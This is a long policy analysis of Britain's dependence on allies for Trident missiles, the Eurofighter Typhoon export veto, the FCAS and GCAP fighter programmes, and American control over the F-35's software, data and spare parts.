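Britain introduced Trident in 1994. The two countries divide the system as follows.

| Part | Britain's role | The United States' role |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fire and codes | The prime minister decides and a British crew launches | None |
| Submarine | Builds, owns and crews it | Shares reactor technology and the design of the new missile compartment |
| Warhead | Designs, builds and owns it | Supplies some non-nuclear parts |
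| Missile | Draws from a pool it shares with the US Navy | Builds the missiles and stores the pool in Georgia |
| Guidance and targeting | Chooses the targets and prepares the plans | Supplies the equipment and much of the software |
| Maintenance | Services submarines and warheads in Britain | Overhauls the missiles in Georgia |

The missiles have no American lock, and nobody has produced public evidence of a hidden one. Trident steers by its own instruments and by sighting stars, so the United States could not stop it by switching off GPS. Each prime minister also writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the commanders could act on them without hearing from London or Washington.

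The shared missile pool is the weakest point. Britain paid for 58 Trident missiles but owns a share of the stock, not particular missiles. Its submarines collect them at Kings Bay in Georgia and return them there for overhaul. Britain had serviced Polaris itself at Coulport in Scotland, but in 1982 it chose to rely on American maintenance at Kings Bay for Trident to save several hundred million pounds.

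Even the warhead depends partly on the United States. The journalist Lisa West reports in *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (2025) that Britain is designing a new warhead, Astraea, which the ministry calls sovereign. But it has to fit an American missile and will share some non-nuclear technology with a new American warhead, the W93. In 2020 the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to urge members of Congress to fund the W93. Britain had no vote on that funding, and the American cancellation of Skybolt had given it good reason to worry.

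### How long it would last alone

The best-known estimate comes from the Trident Commission, a cross-party group of former ministers and officials convened by the think tank BASIC. In 2014 it concluded that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the British force would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years", according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. The commission favoured keeping nuclear weapons, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. But it worked without classified briefings, as Medact's *Comments on the Trident Commission* points out, and it would have needed them to know how many spare parts Britain holds. BASIC's summary of press coverage, *UK's nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US*, omits the commission's "probably" and gives the life expectancy as months "at best".

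How long Britain could manage after a cut-off also depends on which capability it is trying to keep. A submarine already on patrol would still have working missiles the day after. But Britain also tries to keep one submarine at sea at all times, which requires a steady supply of parts for launchers, fire control and navigation, as well as sound missiles for the next boat. It could probably lose the continuous patrol well before it lost the ability to fire anything. Hoarding spares and using its missiles sparingly might make the force last longer, but Britain would be less confident that each missile would work.

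Official bodies have since described the dependence more often than they have measured it. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy listed missile maintenance as one of the ways Britain depends on the United States, but did not estimate how long the force could operate without that support.

### Is it an independent deterrent?

The government's case rests on who gives the order to launch. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) agrees that the force is completely independent in day-to-day operations and that a prime minister can launch without outside input. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* adds that American help lets Britain keep an "operationally independent" deterrent for much less money. The government's argument is strong for the case the force exists to deter,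 an attack on Britain while the United States stands aside. Moscow would have to assume that the submarine at sea worked, regardless of what was happening at the US missile base in Georgia.

Critics reply that a country isn't independent if its ally can let its weapons wear out. Some apply what they call the 1940 test and ask whether Britain could rely on the system if it stood alone, as it did that year. Some supporters of nuclear weapons share this worry. Admiral Lord West, in *The UK nuclear deterrent*, calls the deterrent the guarantor of last resort but acknowledges how far its servicing, development and operation rely on American goodwill. Without cutting Britain off, a president might be able to influence British policy on other matters by delaying a few deliveries or hinting at delays.

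Britain's leverage against such pressure is also disputed. The air commodore wrote that Britain had recently lent the United States some tritium, a gas used in warheads, but contributed nothing important enough to bargain with. Kwong (2026), in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship*, warns Washington not to underestimate what it gets from the relationship. In his letter to Congress, Biden named one benefit, Britain's commitment of its nuclear forces to NATO. American bases and listening posts in Britain are probably worth more to Washington than any material exchanged under the 1958 agreement, but using them as leverage would put the whole alliance at risk.

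The two sides mostly agree about who does what, but disagree about how long a rupture Britain should prepare for. Developing a new missile takes a decade or more, so a force that could last five years without American help would give Britain some time to find a substitute, while one that could last six months would give it almost none. The ministry presumably knows how long a loaded missile can go between overhauls and whether British engineers could maintain the fire-control software by themselves. If the navy ran a submarine for a year with no American parts, data or engineers, the result would be more persuasive than either side's assurances, but no British government is known to have tried this.

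The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy advised the government to plan to depend less on the United States for nuclear operations. In its response, which the committee published in June 2026, the government said the emphasis should be on "interdependence and not overdependence". It pointed to closer nuclear cooperation with France but gave no plan for servicing the missiles outside the United States. Bowen's proposed second nuclear system would reduce the risk but compete with Trident for money and skilled people.

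### When a test missile fails

Britain's last two known Trident tests failed. In June 2016 a missile from HMS Vengeance veered off course near Florida. In January 2024 a missile from HMS Vanguard fell into the sea close to the submarine after its first-stage motor failed to ignite. The defence secretary, Grant Shapps, was aboard the submarine.

Under the Polaris Sales Agreement, which also governs Trident, American officials inspect and accept each missile before delivery. A British representative may observe and advise but may not overrule them. If a missile is defective, the United States must use its "best endeavors" to have it repaired or replaced, and Britain pays whatever the manufacturer's warranty doesn't cover. Britain must also compensate the United States for losses from "unusually hazardous risks" connected with the British missiles. American law defines those risks, so Congress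 could in principle broaden the definition and increase what Britain has to pay.

The Mutual Defence Agreement similarly makes the recipient responsible for how it uses what it receives, and the supplier gives no warranty. Until 2024 Britain also had to indemnify the United States against any claim over transferred submarine reactors, including claims by injured third parties. The latest amendment replaced this with a waiver of each recipient's own claims against the supplier. The change is somewhat fairer to Britain, but it did not alter the missile indemnity.

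The United States does most of the testing before delivery, and Britain bears most of the consequences if something goes wrong afterwards. Either country can halt a British test, since Britain commands the submarine and the United States provides the missile and the range. The US Navy has a strong reason to find any common fault because it depends on the same pool of missiles. After the 2024 failure, Shapps cited more than 190 successful Trident tests, nearly all of them American, as proof that the missile was reliable.

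Neither government told the public promptly. The House of Commons voted to build new Trident submarines in July 2016, a month after the first failure, but its members didn't learn about the failure until a newspaper reported it the following January.

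## Fighter aircraft built by equal partners

Britain is the junior partner in Trident, but it has usually built fighter aircraft with countries nearer its own size, and none of the partners could finish an aircraft without parts from the others. The main example is the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build together. No partner is strong enough to act as lead nation, so each government can obstruct the rest. Germany held up Britain's plan to sell more Typhoons to Saudi Arabia for more than five years.

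### How four countries share one aircraft

The four governments buy the aircraft through a joint agency called NETMA, which manages their requirements and deals with industry, according to Eurofighter (2022). The supplier is Eurofighter GmbH, a company in Munich that coordinates design, production and upgrades. The national aerospace firms own the company and build the aircraft. Each country's factories make particular sections for every Typhoon, and each country has its own final assembly line.

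The partners based their work shares on how many aircraft each planned to buy. The ownership shares, listed in Eurofighter's *The Programme*, still roughly match the orders planned in the 1980s, but the work shares are based on the smaller orders agreed in the 1990s.

| Country | Orders planned in the 1980s | Share of the company | Orders agreed in the 1990s | Share of those orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
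| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14% |

Tying work to orders gives governments a reason to promise more purchases than they want. Germany cut its plan to 140 aircraft in the 1990s, then added 40 to keep about 30% of the work. Britain later stopped short of the 232 aircraft it had committed to buy. Defence IQ's *UK*, a trade press report, puts Britain's total at 184, including 24 that it diverted to Saudi Arabia, and says Britain denied any obligation to buy more. Exports therefore helped Britain meet part of its commitment to its partners.

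OCCAR, which manages joint European arms programmes, instead picks the most competitive supplier for each piece of equipment and balances the work between countries over many years and programmes. A country that changes its order must compensate the others. For example, France paid the extra cost when it delayed some of its A400M transport aircraft.

The Eurofighter agency and company had little authority of their own. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Brian Phillipson, a former chief executive of Eurofighter GmbH, said that all four governments had to ratify some decisions that were supposedly industry's to make. A government could delay a decision to get its way on something unrelated. Staff at the joint bodies also came under pressure to support their own country's position. Trevor Taylor of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said that a proposed change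 went from one company to the others, and then to the governments, which consulted one another.

The most expensive delay came when the governments took too long to agree to order the second batch of aircraft (Tranche 2). Factories slowed down and then had to build up again, which Phillipson said led to "a huge bill", though he gave no figure. One committee member said the estimated cost had risen from £7 billion in 1985 to £22.9 billion in 2011. Not all of the increase came from joint management, because the early estimates were too optimistic and prices rose generally.

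Tim Rowntree, a former director of OCCAR, told the same hearing that every change of government blocked Eurofighter to some extent. Phillipson, who spent more than 20 years at the centre of the programme, recalled that national elections caused few interruptions and local industrial policy caused much more trouble. His account is probably more reliable. Rowntree also found that once a programme had more than two or three members, a lone objector felt pressure to give way. Germany took a long time to yield to such pressure over Saudi Arabia.

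### A veto the partners had tried to rule out

In 2006 the German government told parliament that, under an agreement of October 1986, none of the four Typhoon partners may hinder another's sales (*Lieferung von Eurofighter Kampfflugzeugen an Saudi-Arabien*). It said that a country that refuses to license its own parts must let the exporting partner set up another source and, if necessary, pay for it. Press reports, by contrast, usually say that each country has a veto over Typhoon exports, and Taylor believed that the partners' secret memoranda gave them one.

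The same answer explains how Germany could block a sale anyway. Every German-made part needs a German export licence, even if it is only going to a factory in Britain, and the German government can refuse the licence on legal or political grounds. German firms make the centre fuselage and parts of the engine and cockpit section. Without these parts, British workers can't complete a Typhoon. Taylor may have had other documents in mind, but control of supply, backed by German law, is enough to explain the veto.

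A country's share of the work therefore makes little difference to its power to block a sale. Spain, with about 14%, could stop one as effectively as Britain, with 37%. A single company can be enough to give a country that power. According to Janes, Germany blocked a sale of Meteor air-to-air missiles to Saudi Arabia, reportedly worth $1.1 billion. It could do so because one German firm, Bayern-Chemie, makes the missile's propulsion system.

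The 1986 remedy seems strong as written but could take years to carry out, because a new supplier would need drawings, tools, trained workers and approval for its parts. The customer could buy a French Rafale instead. Aviation Week's *UK Prime Minister Lobbying Germany Over Eurofighter Sale To Saudi Arabia* cites newspaper reports that Britain considered using a legal clause to force Germany out of the programme temporarily and have the other partners make the German-made parts. Britain is not known to have done so. Late in 2023 the German government was asked whether it might owe damages for its refusal, and in the Bundesregierung's *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien* it declined to discuss the question, calling it hypothetical.

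### Saudi Arabia and Turkey

The German government had been much more relaxed about the first Saudi sale, of 72 Typhoons. In 2006 it told parliament that Britain had not consulted it beforehand, but it called the deal an important export success. It left the political judgement mainly to Britain.

In March 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more Eurofighters. That October, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, and Germany halted arms exports to the kingdom. Germany also objected to the Saudi role in Yemen's civil war. The coalition that took office in Berlin in 2021 had agreed not to approve arms exports to countries fighting in Yemen. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz was still saying there would be no decision on the Eurofighters any time soon.

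The war in Gaza changed the German position. On 7 January 2024 the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said during a visit to Israel that Germany would no longer oppose the British sale. The Aviationist's *Germany Drops Objection To Supplying Eurofighter Jets To Saudi Arabia* (2024) reports that the economy minister, Robert Habeck, agreed. He acknowledged that Saudi Arabia's human rights record still fell short of German standards, but said that Saudi missiles were helping to protect Israel.

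Britain did not get an order soon after receiving permission, and in July 2025 its first Typhoon export since 2017 looked likely to go to Turkey instead, according to Forces News' *UK and Turkey sign deal*. Germany had blocked that sale too, because of Turkey's tensions with Greece. Germany's Security Council then approved the sale of 40 aircraft, according to Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). Turkey ordered 20 from Britain that October for about £8 billion.

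### What the veto cost

Estimates of the value of the lost or delayed Saudi deal range from just over £5 billion to the £10 billion reported in Tran's *Germany, Eurofighter and Saudi Arabia* (2024). British factories make only a little over a third of each aircraft, so the other partners lost work too. German firms would have built almost as much as British ones. Export orders keep factories busy between domestic orders, and the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025) that the veto had significantly affected Britain's ability to sustain its combat aircraft industry.

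Other lost sales are harder to blame on Germany. RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) lists India, South Korea, Finland, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland among the countries that decided against the Typhoon. Finland and Switzerland bought the F-35, and would very likely have done so regardless of Germany's export policy.

The veto may have done more damage to Germany's reputation as a partner. In 2019 Anne-Marie Descôtes, the French ambassador in Berlin, complained that German export controls were unpredictable rather than strict. She wrote that some licence applications took more than a year and that more and more companies were choosing "German-free" designs, with no German parts. The German government rejected her description and called its policy restrictive and responsible.

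### The case for letting a supplier say no

A government can't easily take back a fighter it has sold, and the buyer may fly it for 30 years. The country that assembles the aircraft has the most to gain from selling it, so it may be the worst judge of the buyer. A partner with a smaller stake can ask awkward questions. The Saudi-led coalition's air strikes in Yemen killed thousands of civilians, and German voters could fairly object to German parts being used in that war. If the main danger is arming a government that will misuse the aircraft, it makes sense to require several approvals, even if some sales are lost.

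But the German refusal probably did little to restrain Saudi Arabia, which already had 72 Typhoons and a large fleet of American F-15s. New aircraft ordered in 2018 would have taken years to arrive, and a truce largely stopped the air war in April 2022. Germany later lifted its objection because Saudi Arabia had become useful in defending Israel, although Habeck admitted that the Saudi human rights record still wasn't good enough.

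A supplier's veto works much better when the buyer has no other supplier. The Saudis could approach France, which can sell the Rafale without Germany's approval. Germany's veto would also have been fairer to Britain if the partners had agreed in advance what conduct would disqualify a buyer. Companies could then have planned around the rule, even a strict one, without having to guess what the next German coalition would decide.

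European governments have tried to make such decisions more predictable. The Schmidt-Debré agreement, which France and Germany reached in the 1970s, lets either country block exports of jointly made equipment only for national security reasons, according to Kyiv Post. Britain has now joined a newer agreement with France, Germany and Spain that makes export licences easier to get in joint projects, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report*. Italy, the other Typhoon partner, is not part of that agreement.

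The UK government's *Open General Export Licence Military Goods Collaborative Project Typhoon* is a standing licence that lets British firms send Typhoon parts to partner countries without a new decision on each shipment. It covers final exports to Saudi Arabia, Turkey and three Gulf states only if the parts are for maintenance.

### The Franco-German fighter that nobody could lead

France left the talks that led to the Eurofighter in 1985 and built the Rafale alone. In 2017 it started another joint fighter project with Germany, and Spain joined two years later. Their Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to combine a new fighter with drones and a shared data network. Dassault, which makes the Rafale, represented France, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

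Dassault and Airbus never agreed on who was in charge of the fighter. Dassault was supposed to lead, and argued that a leader must be able to choose suppliers and settle design questions. Airbus represented two of the three paying countries and did not want to become a subcontractor. The companies also quarrelled over intellectual property. Dassault was reluctant to share know-how from its earlier aircraft, while German politicians wanted enough of it for Germany to maintain and upgrade the new fighter by itself.

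Both sides had a reasonable case. Eurofighter had shown how slowly a design develops when nobody has the authority to settle arguments. But Germany would have little more operational independence than an export customer if it paid for a large part of the fighter and still couldn't modify it.

Exports added to the mistrust, since France depends heavily on foreign sales and had seen Germany block British ones. In 2023 members of the Bundestag asked whether the "German-free" trend explained France's wish to run the fighter project itself. The German government said it had no evidence of this and would not comment on press reports about French intentions.

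D'Urso (2026) reports in *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program* that the joint fighter collapsed in June 2026 because the two sides had not reached an industrial agreement. According to Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026), nine years and €4 billion had not produced a prototype. Either company could block the fighter without a formal veto, because it could not go ahead until both agreed.

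Airbus then formed a group called Team Gen 6 with seven other German firms and several Spanish ones (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). The existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026, and the firms asked Berlin to keep paying for the work (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). Germany could also buy more F-35s or try to join the rival project that Britain, Italy and Japan had started.

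### The Global Combat Air Programme

That project, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), aims to put a new fighter into service in 2035. All three countries are full partners, unlike the members of the American-led F-35 programme, who joined in tiers. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), signed in Tokyo in December 2023, created a joint government body. It has a steering committee, on which each country has the same number of representatives, and an agency that can sign contracts for all three. The headquarters is in Britain, and the first chief executive came from Japan.

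BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint company designing the aircraft. Its first chief executive is Marco Zoff, an Italian. British officials and companies had studied what went wrong with Eurofighter, and much of the design is a response to those problems.

| Problem on Eurofighter | What GCAP does about it | How it has gone so far |
|---|---|---|
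| National governments had to ratify company decisions | One agency places contracts, and one company has more authority over the design | The treaty leaves the steering committee's decision rules to a separate arrangement |
| No treaty supported the programme | A partner must consult the others and then give 12 months' notice to leave | All three were still members in autumn 2026 |
| The partners fixed work shares very early | They intend to share the work equally but adjust the details over time | Italy has complained about access to British technology |
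| Partners refused export licences | Each must support the others' exports as far as possible | Untested, because there is no aircraft to sell yet |

The export terms are friendlier in tone than Eurofighter's but weaker in that they have no equivalent of the 1986 duty to pay for another supplier. Article 50 obliges each country to support its partners' exports "to the maximum extent possible", within its own laws and with regard to its national security. If one objects, the three must hold high-level talks, but the treaty provides no court or arbitrator for disputes between the governments. Phillipson was nevertheless impressed that Japan had offered to guarantee supplies when a partner exports, including direct deliveries to the customer. He had never seen a European government promise as much.

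Japan had tightly restricted weapons sales for decades and had to change its rules to make exports possible. In March 2024 its cabinet agreed to allow GCAP exports to 15 countries that had signed defence equipment agreements with Tokyo. Saudi Arabia, the Typhoon's biggest export customer, was not one of them. If Britain wants to sell the new fighter to Riyadh, Japan could be in the position Germany was in after 2018.

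In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, accused Britain of holding back technology from Italy and Japan, which the British government denied. Italy can enforce little under the treaty, because Article 5 commits the partners to support transfers among themselves but allows the same exceptions for national law and security as Article 50. The dispute resembles Germany's with Dassault, though so far it has not stopped the work.

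The programme has also moved more slowly than planned. Taylor told MPs in January 2024 that formal development would begin in 2025. The governments awarded a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026, according to *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026). Edgewing opened the first of its three national engineering sites in October, in Turin.

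All three partners would have to agree to admit Germany or another country. Zoff has said that Edgewing could take in more industrial partners without undue delay, according to Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter*. Phillipson thought a new partner would be manageable once production began but "extremely disruptive" during development. Germany would bring money and experienced engineers, but also the export licensing system that held up the Typhoon.

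GCAP has probably handled Eurofighter's management problem better than its export problem. If the three governments let it, a stronger agency can stop them from reopening every design decision, but it can't issue a Japanese export licence.

### Who can ground the aircraft

Each partner's military aviation authority decides whether the aircraft is safe enough for its own air force to fly. The four Eurofighter countries agreed to put a common European rule, EMAR 21, into their national regulations so that each would not have to do all the certification work itself. ADS's *Eurofighter and NETMA streamline Type and Airworthiness Certification process* explains that they share a certification process under this rule and can delegate parts of it to one another or to industry. The GCAP agency will likewise coordinate airworthiness "in support of national regulations", so it will not replace the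 national authorities.

Any partner in the Eurofighter Typhoon programme can ground its own fleet at once, but none can ground another's. In August 2010 a Saudi pilot died after ejecting from a Spanish Typhoon. Doubts about the seat harness then led Germany to ground its Typhoons and Britain to suspend training flights, each on its own authority. In 2014 Germany stopped accepting new aircraft because of badly finished holes in the rear fuselage, a section it had not built, while the RAF kept flying.

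A false alarm under this arrangement affects only the country that raises it, so a cautious partner can stop flying without first persuading the others. But if every fleet has the same fault, safety depends on the partners and manufacturers warning each other quickly, and on each authority taking foreign warnings seriously. A country could try to force a reluctant partner to stop by withholding parts or technical data, but that would probably work too slowly to prevent the next crash.

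The GCAP treaty also requires the joint body to compensate the member governments if the agency's staff cause damage through negligence. But those governments fund the joint body, so they would in effect be compensating themselves. The treaty leaves the details of their contributions to a separate arrangement.

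## The F-35 and dependence on a lead nation

Like the Typhoon, the F-35 fighter contains parts from several countries, but the United States is in charge. The US Department of Defense places most of the contracts and owns the shared spare parts, and an American company, Lockheed Martin, controls the design. The allies who helped pay for the aircraft got factory work and some early influence. Almost none of them could keep their F-35s ready for combat for long without American support.

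### Tiers, contracts and a shared pool of parts

Eight allies joined the development of the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, at three levels set by how much they paid. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) lists Britain as the only Level I partner, contributing $2 billion, or about 8% of the estimated development cost. Italy ($1 billion) and the Netherlands ($800 million) were at Level II. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined at Level III, paying $125 million to $175 million each. A bigger contribution bought more influence over the design and more access to the technology.

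The 2006 production agreement mostly dropped the levels. Firms in partner countries now compete for work on price and quality, so unlike with the Typhoon, a government doesn't earn a fixed share by promising to buy aircraft. Under contract terms reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, partners that paid more for development still normally get their orders first in a shortage, and all partners come before outside buyers. The same terms put the Pentagon in charge of contracting, under American law. A partner can refuse to pay for a contract covering its own aircraft, but the American side decides whether the partner's officials may join the negotiations.

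The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the program, describes itself as the US government's representative. The partners can, however, veto some financial decisions. In the JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), all nine governments consented to a change in planned purchases. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counts nearly 100 rules for splitting costs, and any departure from them requires the consent of every affected participant. Partners are also not obliged to buy anything, because a clause of the 2006 agreement, quoted on openparliament.ca, leaves actual purchases up to each country.

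The partners' rights over sales to outsiders are less equal. Under a related agreement on testing the aircraft, the United States may transfer jointly developed equipment to other countries, while its partners need written American consent to do so. No F-35 partner has the leverage that Germany had over British Typhoon sales.

The participants also share spare parts, major repairs and training. The Pentagon owns the pool of parts, and contractors manage it at more than 50 sites around the world. The Congressional Research Service notes that one contractor lost over a million parts, worth more than $85 million, in about four years. Sharing saves each country the expense of keeping a complete stock. But if Washington cut a country off, that country would have only the parts it owned and any American property it was willing to seize.

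### Britain threatens to leave

In March 2006 Lord Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, went to Washington and threatened to cancel an order for 150 aircraft unless Britain got full access to their software. According to The Washington Times (2006), the order was worth $21 billion, and without that access the United States could have switched the jets off without warning.

Drayson told Congress that Britain needed "operational sovereignty". FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that he defined this as being able to operate, maintain and upgrade the aircraft "as we see fit and without recourse to others". Australia made a similar demand. Tom Burbage, who ran the programme at Lockheed Martin, called the issue more emotional than factual because every partner's companies had been able to do their assigned work. But a company needs far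 less information to make tail sections than an air force needs to change the software during a war.

Later that year President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, issued a joint statement promising that Britain could use and upgrade the aircraft in a way that "retains operational sovereignty" (FlightGlobal). Officials still had to work out the details. In December the House of Commons Defence Committee, unconvinced, urged the ministry to put most of its effort and money into a "Plan B" if the assurances did not arrive by the end of the year, according to FlightGlobal. A good Plan B would have been hard to find because Britain had already spent £560 million on the project and wanted a version that could fly from its future aircraft carriers.

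Drayson signed the production agreement on 12 December and said he had received "the necessary assurances" (FlightGlobal). Signing did not commit Britain to buy the aircraft (DefenceTalk), so he kept some leverage. By then, however, the ministry was using a softer definition of operational sovereignty that dropped the phrase "without recourse to others". The Engineer reported the new definition as control over "essential aspects" of the aircraft, such as repairing it, upgrading it and certifying it as safe to fly.

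In November 2009 the Pentagon announced that it would not release the F-35's source code to anyone. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted in TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, adds that Britain had also asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft. The United States finally refused that request the same year, expecting partners to assume it would always act in good faith. The British government replied that it had the data it needed so far and was confident of getting the rest. Britain had a promise of help with particular tasks but lacked the means to do them alone.

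### Is there a kill switch?

After Washington paused military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, European newspapers returned to an old fear and asked whether the United States could disable an ally's F-35s remotely. Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* quotes the Joint Program Office as saying, "There is no kill switch." General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said, "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defence ministry went further than Vansina, saying that the jets could not be blocked remotely through their electronics and that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use them in its own defence.

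No evidence of a hidden off-switch in the F-35 has ever emerged. Buyers can't verify the foreign denials because they don't have the source code, which runs to some eight million lines. But the Pentagon would have good reasons not to want a switch. American squadrons fly the same aircraft, so an enemy who discovered the switch might use it against them, and using it once on an ally could ruin the export business. TWZ also notes that grounding a customer's jets through the support network would breach the contract.

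The United States could do most of the damage of an off-switch by ending its support for an ally's F-35s. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that jets without updates could still fly but would be "much more likely to be shot down". Without spare parts and American maintainers, she added, they would not fly for long.

### What the United States controls

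The mission data file is the most sensitive item. It describes the radars and missiles that a pilot may meet. The aircraft uses it to identify these threats from faint signals and plot a route that minimizes its chance of being detected. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) cites Sweetman's view that these files need rapid and frequent updates during a conflict.

Allies do much of the work on F-35 mission data files themselves, but they do it in Florida. Britain, Australia and Canada run a joint centre at Eglin Air Force Base, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024), and Sweetman puts its staff at about 90. Other countries used an American-run centre until May 2026, when a US Air Force squadron took over its work (DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026)). The squadron's parent unit, the 350th Spectrum Warfare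 Wing, says that the allies pay the whole cost of this support but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States. American rules also reserve certain jobs for US citizens. Aronson, in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, reports that Italy completed a file on its own within this arrangement. Italy therefore has people who know how to write one, but they would lose the laboratory and the test ranges if Washington ended their access.

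The files reach the aircraft through a computer network called ALIS (the Autonomic Logistics Information System), which the Pentagon is gradually replacing with ODIN (the Operational Data Integrated Network). Crews also use the network to order parts, track maintenance and download sensor recordings. The network is not connected to the flight controls, according to The Aviationist, so losing it would not bring down a jet in the air.

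The United States also controls new software releases, most spare parts, and the integration of new weapons. Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that customers may not open and must send to approved sites for repair. Britain has waited years for Lockheed Martin to fit two European-made missiles, Meteor and SPEAR 3, to its aircraft and now expects them in the early 2030s. A country that cannot add a weapon itself has to wait its turn, although the delay in this case is not a political sanction.

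No government has published a test of a complete cut-off, so the times below are rough estimates.

| What Washington withdraws | What happens to an ally's fleet | When it starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mission data updates | The jets fly, but recognise new or altered radars less reliably | Days or weeks in a war, months in peacetime |
| ALIS and ODIN | Crews have to track maintenance and plan missions by other means | Within weeks |
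| Spare parts and repairs | Mechanics strip some jets to keep others flying | Weeks for the first jets, months for most of the fleet |
| Software releases | The jets keep their old abilities and their old faults | Years |
| Weapons integration | Pilots can use only the types of weapon already fitted | Years, or sooner if stocks run out |

An air force could perhaps manage without ALIS if it had plenty of parts, or without new parts if it knew exactly which jets were closest to failing, but it would struggle if it lost both ALIS and the supply of new parts.

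Withholding spare parts is probably the quickest way to shrink an ally's usable fleet in peacetime, because parts are scarce even for the United States. GAO found that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 67% in 2021. Part of the latest fall came from accepting new jets with unfinished software. If Belgium's 34 aircraft did no better, about 15 would be usable on a typical day before any parts were withheld.

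The Pentagon itself depends on its contractors. GAO has reported since 2014 that the government lacks much of the technical data for the aircraft, and its maintainers cannot repair some corrosion without a contractor's help. But an ally could not bypass Washington by appealing to Lockheed Martin, because the company needs the US government's permission to export.

Justin Bronk of RUSI accepts that the dependence is real but thinks critics of the F-35 are worrying about the wrong thing. He argues that a European air force that relies on American satellites, targeting and munitions would be in trouble with any fighter if it lost that support. He is right about a complete break, but Washington could also delay a few deliveries, and a country with a less dependent aircraft would be better able to wait out the delay.

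Greg Bagwell, a former senior RAF officer, points out that dependence runs both ways. BAE Systems, the British company that makes the F-35's tail, earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023. When the pandemic closed British factories, F-35 deliveries slowed. Britain could therefore slow the production of new jets, though Lockheed Martin's chief executive has since said he may add second and third suppliers for some parts. The United States could weaken the jets Britain already has, which is a more serious threat in a crisis.

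### The Dutch "jailbreak"

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". He meant that a country could make the aircraft accept software the manufacturer had not approved. He gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively.

Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, thought jailbreaking the jet's software might be technically possible but doubted that it would help much. The Dutch would still have to reproduce the mission data themselves. Lockheed Martin might sue, and Washington could respond by cutting off spare parts, if it had not already, which would soon ground the jets anyway. The comparison with a phone is also too optimistic, because anyone can buy an iPhone to experiment on and share methods for breaking into it.

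Tuinman also said, more usefully, that even without updates the F-35 would remain better than other fighters. That may well be true for some time against an enemy whose radars have not changed much, but it would become less true as the enemy learned and spare parts ran out.

### Turkey's expulsion

Turkey was a full partner in the F-35 programme. It planned to buy 100 of the jets, and its factories made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use S-400 radars operating near F-35s to learn how to detect the jets.

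The United States increased the pressure in steps. In April 2019 it stopped delivering F-35 equipment to Turkey. In June it set a deadline of 31 July for Turkey to give up the Russian S-400 system, and soon stopped training Turkish pilots. The first S-400 parts landed near Ankara on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the programme. Congress then restricted the use of funds to deliver the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020). The restriction made it harder for a president to reverse the decision. In 2021 the remaining partners replaced the 2006 agreement with one that left Turkey out.

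Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion. It formally owned four jets, which its pilots trained on in Arizona, but the jets never left the United States. In 2020 the US Air Force bought eight other jets that Lockheed Martin had planned to build for Turkey. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish industry would lose more than $9 billion of future work, and that finding other suppliers would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. Norway and the Netherlands took over engine maintenance that Turkey was supposed to do.

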